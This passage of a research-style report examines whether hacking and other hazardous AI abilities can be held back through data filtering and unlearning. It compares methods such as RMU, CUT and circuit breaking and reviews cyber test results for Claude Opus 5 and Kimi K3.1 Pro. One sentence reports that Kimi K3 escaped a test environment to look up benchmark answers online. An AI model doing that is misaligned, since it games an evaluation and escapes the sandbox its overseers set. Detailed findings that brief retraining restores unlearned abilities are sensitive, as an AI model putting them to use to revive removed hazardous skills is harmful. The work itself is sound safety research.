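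Leaving out programming or mathematics could weaken a model much more than leaving out medicine or biology, because programming and mathematics are skills that other abilities may depend on, while medicine and biology are largely bodies of fact. For some years many researchers believed that training on code made models better at reasoning in general. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a model trained on both code and ordinary text outperformed text-only models on most reasoning tasks, even though few of the tasks involved programming. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the model with code was probably also trained on more data, about 42 billion tokens against 26.5 billion.

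Petty and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with models of 374 million parameters. In one set of runs, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and raised the share of code from zero to 90%. In another, they added code to 132 billion tokens of ordinary text. In both, more code made the models better at arithmetic and at translating sentences into logical notation, but worse at general knowledge and at tasks about word parts and implied meaning. With a fixed total, arithmetic was best when code made up 40 to 50% of the text. Across a large, varied set of tasks, more code widened the differences in performance between tasks but did not significantly change the average. A developer who left out code would therefore lose some formal skills and gain some knowledge. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pooled results from existing models, puts the best share of code for reasoning in ordinary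 language at 15 to 25%, so removing all of it would probably make that reasoning somewhat worse.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment, reported in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They built a collection of about 10 trillion tokens and trained models on all of it, on a version without code, and on a version without mathematics. Text from the remaining subjects replaced what was removed, so the number of training tokens stayed the same. As expected, removing code sharply lowered programming scores, and removing mathematics lowered mathematics scores. The table shows how much scores for other abilities changed when the subject was included.

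| Subject included | Benchmark | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Code | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.4% |
| Code | MATH (harder mathematics) | −23% |
| Code | OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | −47% |
| Code | HellaSwag (common sense) | −2% |
| Mathematics | CodeForces (programming contests) | +37% |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | +11% |
| Mathematics | CruxEval (reasoning about code) | −17% |
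| Mathematics | HellaSwag (common sense) | −3% |

Leaving out code made the models better at mathematics, while leaving out mathematics made them worse at programming contests. This held for models of different sizes and designs. But the total amount of training text was fixed, so models trained without code got more mathematics, which must explain part of their gain. Zhao, Fang and colleagues also defined code narrowly, as programs stripped of comments and explanations. They kept text that mixes code with prose, such as tutorials and worked examples in finance or science, in both versions of the training data. They think this mixed text accounts for much of the benefit to reasoning that earlier studies credited to code.

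Programming ability's dependence on mathematics data also varied with the kind of mathematics text. Replacing part of the mathematics data with more structured, step-by-step material raised average mathematics scores by 18% and lowered scores on programming benchmarks by only about 1%. Some mathematics in the training data helps with programming contests, but better mathematics data did not automatically improve programming ability.

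Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a different result for code in *MobileLLM-R1*. They trained small models on a set of text collections, leaving out one collection each time, and measured loss on sample texts about code, mathematics and general knowledge. Leaving out StarCoder, a large collection of code, made the models worse at mathematics as well as code, while leaving out the collections of mathematical text made them worse mainly at mathematics. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of general web pages, did the most damage and hurt all three. The two teams defined code differently and measured mathematics differently, and predicting mathematical text well is not the same as solving olympiad problems. In both experiments, though, leaving out a specialised subject hurt that subject most.

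### A spillover share for mathematics

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes an experiment that comes close to measuring the spillover share directly. The developers trained an existing model further on 400 billion tokens of code, then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics, and tested it before this training and after each stage. The score after the code stage is what a developer would get by withholding the mathematics training, and the spillover share can be calculated from the three scores with the formula in the first section. All scores are percentages.

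| Test | Before | After code | After code, then mathematics | Spillover share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.0 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 5% |
| GSM8K | 2.9 | 5.9 | 21.9 | 16% |
| CMATH (Chinese school mathematics) | 12.3 | 19.9 | 39.7 | 28% |
| GSM8K, solved by writing a program | 2.7 | 12.4 | 17.4 | 66% |
| MATH, solved by writing a program | 2.3 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 108% |

Training on code improved the model's mathematics only a little when it had to reason in words. When it could write a program to find the answer, code training alone produced most of the gain, and all of it on the harder benchmark. The model was weak and its scores were low, so the exact shares mean little. But the difference between the two cases is large. It matters for dangerous abilities because a model may be able to do a task it was not trained on by using a general skill that its developer wants to keep.

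Training on mathematics alone gave 13.1% on MATH, so the 400 billion tokens of code had added about two points. Mixing the code and mathematics in one stage gave 12.1%, one point lower than mathematics alone.

Abilities can be even more separate in the later stages of training. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), researchers trained some models to solve competition mathematics and others to write programs. Every model, including those that had no pretraining, failed to generalise to the other subject. This seems to conflict with the forum argument from the first section that training on logic puzzles raises mathematics scores. Pretraining might explain the difference, since a model that has already read some mathematics may need only practice in careful reasoning to use it.

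### Subjects without clean edges

All these experiments depend on researchers being able to tell one subject from another, which can be difficult. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) gives an example. Its developers assembled a better collection of mathematical web pages and found that models trained on it also improved at programming, which was not a goal. When they looked for the reason, they found millions of pages with snippets of code, which earlier collections had often lost or garbled. A developer who filtered out code but kept this collection would still have been teaching the model to program.

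This difficulty is greater for hacking, because text about attacking software overlaps with text about defending it, and both overlap with ordinary programming. Whether filtering can limit an ability that overlaps so much with useful ones was still an open question in August 2026, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Judging by the experiments with code, dropping all programming text would probably do only modest harm to a model's general reasoning, but it would destroy one of its most valuable abilities. Dropping only the security text would do far less harm, but the model would keep its programming skill and could use it to work out much of what was missing. The spillover share for hacking is therefore likely to be well above the near-zero share for medicine.

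## Suppressing an ability after training

Once a model is finished, filtering comes too late, and the cheaper option is unlearning, which trains the finished model to do badly on a chosen subject. (Anthropic, by contrast, tried to reduce hacking skill in Claude Opus 5 during training.)

Unlearning has reduced several models' scores on questions about biological weapons almost to the level of guessing, while lowering their general test scores by only a point or two. This looks like good evidence that a dangerous ability can be separated from general ability, but brief retraining often restores the lost ability, which suggests that it stayed in the weights.

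### The forget and retain terms

Most methods need two collections of text: a forget set about the subject to suppress, such as papers on engineering viruses, and a retain set of ordinary text. They train the model to minimise

L = L_forget + w · L_retain.

L_forget is small when the model handles the forget set badly, and L_retain is small when it handles the retain set as it did before. The weight w sets how much L_retain counts. Without L_retain, training could easily make L_forget small by ruining the whole model.

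*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of forget term. In gradient difference, L_forget is the model's usual prediction loss with the sign reversed, so training makes its predictions on the forget set as bad as possible. Maximising entropy trains the model to give every next token the same probability. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text.

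RMU grew out of a method called CUT, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced. Let h_old(x) be the original model's activations at a chosen layer for a text x, and h_new(x) the altered model's. Then

L_forget = average of ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x) − c·v‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖² over the retain set

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares. The forget term pushes the activations for hazardous text a distance c in the direction v, and the retain term holds all other activations in place. To find v, Li and colleagues gave the original model the sentences "You are a novice at penetration testing" and "You are an expert at penetration testing" (authorised hacking), and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They did the same for other keywords. RMU uses a random direction instead.

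Circuit breaking has much the same retain term, but its forget term is the average of max(0, cos(h_new(x), h_old(x))). The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Once it reaches 0, the later layers no longer receive the pattern they need to process the text.

### Losses on WMDP and on general tests

Researchers mostly test these methods on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues published along with CUT. It has 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous information, such as its precursors or components, so that the benchmark would not help an attacker. As a check, Li and colleagues also tested models on 122 biology questions that they had kept private because they were too sensitive. Scores on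 these resembled scores on the public questions before and after unlearning.

Their forget sets contained biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, not the benchmark questions. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports the best recent result with full figures. Its null-space constraint allows only weight changes that barely affect how the model processes retained text. If x is an activation from that text and ΔW is the change in a layer's weights, then ΔW·x must be close to zero. The table shows percentage scores before and after unlearning.

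| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUT on Zephyr 7B (2024) | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| CUT on Yi 34B (2024) | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| Null-space method, biology only (2026) | 63.6 → 27.3 | not a target | 57.7 → 56.5 |
| Null-space method, cybersecurity only (2026) | not a target | 44.7 → 27.7 | 57.7 → 57.5 |
| RMU in the 2026 tests, biology only | 63.6 → 24.7 | not a target | 57.7 → 23.0 |

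RMU ruined the model in the 2026 tests, although the closely related method CUT had lowered Zephyr's score by only 1.5 points in 2024. People who propose a method probably tune it more carefully than its rivals, so the collateral damage in any one experiment depends on the method and the tuning as well as on the ability. The smallest loss anyone has achieved is therefore the most informative figure, because the unavoidable loss cannot be larger. Other 2026 work also reports small losses. *SAUL* (2026) tuned several methods until Zephyr 7B scored about 25% on WMDP, and with the best of them the model still scored 54% on MMLU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a new method that beat RMU on both benchmarks, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and for Yi 34B.

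An average over MMLU can hide damage to subjects close to the target. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if a model fell from 60% to guessing on one of them, an average that counts all subjects equally would drop by only 0.6 points. Li and colleagues found such damage in Zephyr, which kept its scores in college biology and college computer science but did much worse in virology and computer security, including introductory material.

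Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured this damage for 12 methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, three methods changed almost nothing, and four reduced the model to guessing on everything near the target and badly damaged its general abilities. The other five fell in between. RMU lowered accuracy by 48% on WMDP and by 28% on MMLU's questions in virology, college biology and computer security. Guessing would have lowered accuracy on those neighbouring subjects by about 59%, so the model lost nearly half of what it knew about them. The null-space method did much less damage, lowering accuracy on neighbouring subjects by one point when the target was biology and by three when it was cybersecurity.

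The damage also depends on the model. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how much unlearning altered a model's sensitivity to changes in its weights, separately for target text and neighbouring text. By this measure, RMU affected target text more than neighbouring text in two Llama models, affected neighbouring text at least as much as target text in Zephyr, and had almost no effect on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

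### Suppression and removal

A model that fails a test may lack the ability or may have it and not show it. Siddiqui and colleagues report that training on examples of good behaviour or on people's preferences mostly suppresses abilities, so someone can still bring them back. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) gave an early explanation in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A few steps of further training on a task that needs the covered ability revive it.

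Unlearning was meant to go further and remove the knowledge itself. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the right answers in the altered model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that would extract the knowledge had still not succeeded after seven hours, though it had worked on the original model almost at once. They took both results as signs that CUT did more than mask the knowledge.

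Retraining is a stricter test, and most methods fail it. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiment, a model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points on WMDP after brief retraining, roughly all that it had lost. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested Zephyr 7B after it had been trained to avoid the forget text. Brief retraining raised its accuracy on WMDP biology from 26% to 51%, and a stronger version of the test raised it to 63%, close to the 65.5% that Li and colleagues measured in the original model. Adding a new protection kept accuracy to 36%.

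O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking lowered WMDP biology scores about as well as filtering, with only a minor effect on general abilities. But it can fail even without an attacker, because it quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on harmless Wikipedia text. Filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge after the same training. However, circuit breaking kept models from using hazardous information in the prompt, which filtering does not do.

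Resistance to retraining can also be a sign of damage. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, retraining recovered almost nothing in models that the suppression methods had badly damaged, probably because those models could no longer do much. In the *SAUL* comparison, a model treated with a method designed to resist retraining scored only 41% on MMLU, about 13 points below the best. A developer who wants a lasting result may have to give up much more general ability than the headline figures suggest.

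### Separating facts from what they share

Sondej and Yang (2025) trace the failures to shared patterns that unlearning breaks and retraining repairs, in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. When they made a model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, the same weight changes affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. A model can become less likely to answer "Paris" by losing either the fact or the meaning of "capital".

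Their solution, CIR, uses principal components computed from a model's activations instead of benchmark scores. The largest components capture patterns common to many texts, which are unlikely to be specific to the target. CIR subtracts 24 of these components from the activations and 36 from the training signals that determine how to change them, then computes the weight changes from what is left. It stops when the model's loss on ordinary text has risen by 0.1%, because retraining reversed only the unlearning done after that point.

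On Llama 3.1 8B, CIR reduced accuracy after retraining over 30 times as much as circuit breaking did. It did a thirtieth of the damage to general performance and took less than three seconds of computing on one chip per fact. Here the small general loss does suggest that the knowledge was separate from general ability, because it stayed lost after retraining. But CIR had an easier task than CUT. Sondej and Yang wrote three sentences for each of 347 benchmark questions and made the model unlearn those sentences, which shows that a developer can erase a list of known facts. A model could still have related knowledge that was not on the list.

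### Deleting or rescaling weights

A more direct approach is to find the weights that hold an ability and set them to zero. This often fails in ordinary models because, as Sondej and Yang note, a model can adapt units with a similar role and quickly relearn what it lost. It works better when developers have prepared for the deletion during training. In *Gradient Routing*, researchers steered learning from 20 virology-related tokens into a small reserved part of a 700-million-parameter model, then deleted that part. Even after brief retraining on virology, the model's loss was 0.182 higher on WMDP's biology text and only 0.032 higher on general text. The increase on the biology text was still 0.171 when they left the 20 tokens out of the measurement, so most of the effect was on text they had not labelled.

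Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, changed weights without aiming at any ability. A standard decomposition describes each weight matrix as a set of directions, each with a strength σ. If g is the geometric mean of the strengths, the new strength is

σ_new = g · (σ/g)^(1+k).

A positive k makes strong directions stronger and weak ones weaker, while a negative k makes their strengths more even. With k = −0.15, for example, a direction four times as strong as the mean becomes about 3.2 times as strong. The researchers tried nine values of k from −0.2 to 0.2 on five Llama and Qwen models. They tested the models on 118 subtasks, such as law questions and logic puzzles, and on some other benchmarks.

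Some values of k raised some of a model's scores and lowered others, whereas all the scores should have moved together if the model had only one ability. At k = −0.15, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 32% to 55% on school mathematics problems that it had to answer without showing its working, while its average on MMLU-Pro fell from 45% to 32%. At k = 0.2, the largest Qwen model gained seven points on one set of exam questions and lost four on another. Large positive values of k usually lowered all scores, especially on language understanding and deduction.

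The reported gains are exaggerated because Luan and colleagues chose the best k for each test from scores on that same test. Some gains may also come from how a model presents its answers. One Qwen model scored 2% on a four-choice puzzle about timetables, far below guessing, and 52% after the change, so the original model probably had the ability but its answer format hid it. The three abilities that Luan and colleagues used to summarise the results (factual knowledge, language understanding and deduction) accounted for only 26% of the variation in the subtask changes. The experiment is evidence that changing a model's weights can trade one ability for another, but it gives developers no way to choose which ability to lose.

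### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Lee and colleagues address the retraining problem with distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one. They first showed that a model can behave as if it lacks an ability while its weights still retain it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly identical. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A model that started from random weights and learned the same imitation had no such advantage.

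This suggests unlearning the ability, then distilling the result into a model with random weights. The new model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it does not pick up knowledge that those outputs never reveal. Lee and colleagues tried this with Korean and with multiplication and division, which are closer to a skill than to a list of facts. Unlearning had lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. Distillation then made models much slower to relearn the target ability, in some cases almost as slow as models whose training data had never included it.

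Starting from random weights costs about as much as pretraining again. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × random noise.

A larger m makes the removal last longer, but the repair then takes more compute. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted retraining as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60–80% as much compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text. This is still most of the compute of a pretraining run, so for a leading model it could delay every ability, which selective removal is meant to avoid. The extra compute is much smaller for a developer who already planned to distil the model into a cheaper one.

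The method worked less well on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B with WMDP as the target. With m at 0.25, the model resisted retraining better but scored about five points lower on MMLU, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. With m at 0.35, MMLU dropped from 55% to 37%, and with m at 0.6 it fell to the level of random guessing. They attribute the drop to the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the model's original training data. That is plausible, but it is unclear how much of the loss came from too little repair and how much from the missing knowledge.

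### What a small general loss implies

Unlearning complicates the equation T = aG + bS, in which a dangerous ability depends on general ability G and on targeted training S. If unlearning only hides the ability, the measured score is

T = aG + bS − H,

where H is how much of the ability it hides. Increasing H lowers T without touching G. General scores would then hold up even if the dangerous ability came entirely from general ability, so a small loss on MMLU fits a separate ability and a hidden one equally well. Retraining can tell them apart, because it shrinks H quickly but has to rebuild knowledge that is really gone.

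By that standard, most unlearning results are weak evidence for or against the general factor. Better evidence comes from the cases in which the loss lasted: the lists of facts that CIR removed, the small distilled models that lost Korean or multiplication, and the models trained on data with certain subjects filtered out. These cases show that a model can lack some knowledge, and perhaps a simple skill, while keeping most of its other abilities.

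Hacking is a harder case. WMDP's cybersecurity questions test what a model knows about attacks, and Zephyr and Yi answered fewer than half of them correctly before unlearning. A low score on these questions would not show that a model with strong programming skill could no longer find flaws in code.

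## Cyber skills held back in Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The experiments on medicine and biology are a poor guide to whether a developer can hold back hacking skills, because hacking shares so much with ordinary programming. Two companies have tried to hold these skills back in models close to the best available. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed security material from the later stages of training Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both models still became far better at hacking than their predecessors.

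### A first attempt with Opus 4.7

Anthropic first described such an attempt in April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7. A week earlier it had announced that it would limit access to Mythos Preview, its strongest model, and test new safeguards on less capable models, of which Opus 4.7 was the first. Anthropic told customers that Opus 4.7 was less advanced at hacking than Mythos Preview, and that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". This could mean that Anthropic tried to remove the abilities, to make the model withhold them, or both.

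The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Opus 4.7 on expert-level hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Opus 4.7 passed 48.6% of them, compared with 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. These scores don't show whether Anthropic's efforts to hold back Opus 4.7's cyber skills worked, because Mythos Preview was more capable overall and would probably have scored higher anyway. Measuring the effect of those efforts would require a second Opus 4.7 trained without them.

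### Opus 5 without cybersecurity training

Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic (2026) introduced Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and any hacking skill the model has probably comes from general improvements. Anthropic ran several tests with the safeguards turned off to compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, which is better at hacking than both other models.

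In OSS-Fuzz, a model searches about 830 parts of open-source programs for flaws, with no hints about where they are, and tries to exploit what it finds. It gets some credit for a crash caused by a memory error and full marks for taking control of the program. In the Firefox test, a model receives a collection of crashes in the part of the browser that runs web pages' code and must turn one into a working attack. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the equivalent part of Chrome and counts how many of 16 steps towards full control a model completes. Anthropic also used nine of the multi-stage attacks on simulated networks in CyScenarioBench, which the security firm Irregular built.

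| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Part of the gap that Opus 5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Firefox, attempts with any success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, steps completed | 40% | 70% | 78% | 79% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
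| CyScenarioBench, attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The last column shows the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 as a share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. For full exploits in Firefox, that is (52.4 − 8.8)/(88.4 − 8.8), or 55%. If Mythos 5 were Opus 5 with hacking training added, these figures would be spillover shares, the part of a gain that occurs without the targeted training.

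Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws and getting partway to an attack, but did less well at finishing one. Anthropic likewise concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities but not at developing exploits. This is probably because finding a flaw is close to what any good programmer does when reviewing code, while using it to take control of a program despite its defences requires skills that are less useful elsewhere.

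The 99% and 31% figures are less reliable than they look. The 99% may reflect a ceiling, since both models succeed on about 80% of targets and may have cracked all the ones that any current model can. The 31% comes from four exploits against 13. If counts this small vary by chance as much as they usually do, the true figure could be anywhere from under 10% to nearly 100%. The Firefox figures are more reliable because they come from 250 attempts per model, though every attempt drew on the same 50 groups of crashes.

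The gap may close within months, even where it is widest. If Opus models kept improving at the rate they did over those eight weeks, they would match Mythos 5's score for full Firefox exploits in about seven weeks, for CyScenarioBench in about 11 and for full OSS-Fuzz exploits in about 18. Progress is rarely that steady, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

Anthropic added a newer test, ExploitGym, with 869 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome and the Linux kernel. Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 and approached Mythos 5 when each model had two hours per flaw. Each model judged whether its own exploit had used the intended flaw, which makes these results harder to trust.

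### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 and found a smaller difference from the Mythos models than Anthropic did. It used three "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model that already has a foothold must reach a goal such as stealing data. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

Opus 5 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, a corporate network range, in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had managed two in ten earlier in the year, according to Digital Watch. A newer range, Doing Life, is similar but has some basic security measures, and no model has finished it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than either Mythos model, but completed fewer steps on average. The third range simulates an industrial control system. Opus 5 completed more of it on average than Mythos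 5 but less than Mythos Preview, the only model to finish it.

The institute judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks. By that measure, leaving out cybersecurity training did not delay this ability. The ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials, so a model can probably get through them with persistence and good planning, without the exploit-writing skills in which Opus 5 lags. Developers train persistence and planning into any model meant for long office or programming tasks.

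These networks have no defenders who respond to an attack, and the institute cautions that real companies have many more defences. The results are therefore weak evidence about attacks on well-protected targets, where skill at writing exploits might matter more.

### Why Mythos 5 is a poor substitute for a twin

Measuring the true spillover share would require an otherwise identical version of Opus 5 trained with cybersecurity tasks included, and Anthropic has not reported one. Mythos 5 is a different model, so it may be better at hacking for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity training.

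The first problem is that we don't know whether Mythos 5 had such training. Mythos Preview, the earlier Mythos model, apparently learned to hack without it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute sees attack skills in general as increasingly a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy. If Mythos 5 also learned to hack this way, Anthropic withheld no training from Opus 5 that Mythos 5 had received. The remaining gap would then come from size or some other difference, and would not be evidence that withholding training works.

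On the other hand, Anthropic specifically describes some models as "not optimized" for hacking, which suggests that the description doesn't apply to all of them. In June 2026, it used nearly the same words about Sonnet 5, a smaller model, and attributed that model's hacking skill to its general capabilities. These statements cover only two models and don't commit the company to the same choice for later ones, such as Opus 5.5.

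Anthropic held back deliberate hacking training from both Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Opus 5, the generally stronger model, completed 33.7% of the CyScenarioBench attacks and produced 99 full exploits on ExploitBench, while Sonnet 5 completed 3.3% and produced none. This is strong evidence that a, the weight of general ability in the equation T = aG + bS, is large for hacking, but it doesn't show how large b, the weight of targeted training, is.

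General scores give some indication of b. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 in every broad area that Anthropic tested, with the largest gains in coding as an agent, using a computer and long office tasks. It matched Mythos 5 on many of these tests and beat it on some. Anthropic also found the two comparable at AI research. If they are about equal in general ability, something more specific must explain why Mythos 5 completes so many more exploits, and cybersecurity training is the obvious candidate. In *Claude Opus 5*, the newsletter writer thezvi attributes Opus 5's weakness at hacking and on biological threats "in part" to Anthropic's avoidance of relevant training.

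The biology results point the other way. On Anthropic's automated tests of knowledge related to biological weapons, Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 and sometimes did slightly better, but Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in that field. Mythos 5 may be better at the hardest version of most tasks, and ordinary benchmarks may be too easy to show it. Writing a working exploit is hard, so a model with that advantage would do better at it whether or not anyone had trained it to hack.

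Opus 5 set new records on several outside benchmarks without cybersecurity training, so any loss in its other abilities was evidently small compared with the gains from other improvements. The same model with cybersecurity training might have been a slightly better programmer, but nobody knows by how much.

Despite the omission, Anthropic gave Opus 5 much the same safeguards as Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, because Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on some tests. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which decides whether to block it. As one exception, Anthropic lets all users search source code for flaws, since this mostly helps people fix their own programs. The safeguards still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely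 to look because they lack the source code.

### Kimi K3 and its weakness at hacking

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was bad at hacking, though no one had announced a plan to make it so. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot published its weights in July 2026, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* ranks the model below only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's hacking skill and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

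| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models, average |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws fully exploited, of 41 | 0 | 20 |
| The Last Ones, step reached, of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |

The average of 76.2% comes from Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the count of fully exploited flaws comes from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 was therefore far behind on hacking despite ranking near the top on coding and reasoning, which a single general ability would not predict. The size of the gap is uncertain because the testers ran only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3, given how they had to host it, and based their overall estimate of its skill on ExploitBench alone. The coding and reasoning ranking also comes from Moonshot itself.

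Moonshot may have left hacking data out of Kimi K3's training by accident. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable, which means training Kimi K3 on that model's best answers. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, this could account for the pattern. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but little hacking. This explanation depends on an accusation. Kimi K3 may instead have had less reinforcement learning than its American rivals on the long, difficult tasks that hacking involves.

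In its own tests, described in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular found that Kimi K3 did well on short, well-defined hacking tasks and was especially good at turning partial access into a complete attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

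### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

In October Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task at once. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the developers noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training grew. They traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. They then removed security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

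Moonshot's account is a reason to read Anthropic's claim about Opus 5 more cautiously. A developer can truthfully say it did not set out to teach hacking even if its coding data contains a good deal of hacking material. Moonshot searched for such material and removed it, which is a stronger form of withholding than what Anthropic describes.

Moonshot also did what Anthropic did not, and tested a version trained without the removal. The test is the company's own. A model receives the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, along with a recently disclosed flaw and a short hint, and has three attempts to build an exploit that works with the program's defences turned on. The version with security data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81.0%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The spillover share is therefore

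(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 83%.

The rule from the first section implies that withholding delayed hacking ability by a fifth of the step from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two models came out about three months apart, so the delay is about three weeks.

The share is probably somewhat too high because the scores are near the top of the scale. The logit from Ruan and colleagues' third equation allows for this by stretching the scale near 0 and 1. On the logit scale, the three scores are −0.69, 1.45 and 2.25, and the share falls to 73%, which corresponds to a delay of about five weeks.

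The size of the test creates a larger uncertainty. Constantin gives a fourth score from it, 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another Chinese model with open weights. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. A multiple of 21 is also possible, but no smaller number fits. If there were 21 tasks, the measured effect of removing the security data was only two tasks, which could easily be luck. The true effect could be zero or several times larger. The gain from 7 tasks to 17 is too big to be luck, so the finding that hacking improved greatly without the security data is much more certain than the exact share.

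Filtering from the start of pretraining might have held back more. Kimi K3.1 Pro starts from the finished Kimi K3, so it kept what Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining, and in Rathi and Radford's experiments filtering lost most of its effect when it began late. The filter for the later stages may also have missed some security material, in which case part of the 83% is due to leakage rather than general skill. Moonshot's experiment measures what a company can achieve by editing the last stages of training, which are also the cheapest to edit.

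Even so, the released model's hacking skill grew much faster than its ordinary coding skill. It scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long programming projects, about five points above Kimi K3's 55.95%, while its hacking score rose by almost 48 points. Points on two tests aren't equivalent, but the comparison fits a common pattern in which a model becomes able to complete a long chain of steps once it is reliable enough at each one. If an exploit takes 20 steps and a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it will finish the chain 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. A small general improvement could therefore look like a sudden gain in hacking, and leaving out security exercises would do little to prevent it.

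### What the released Kimi model kept

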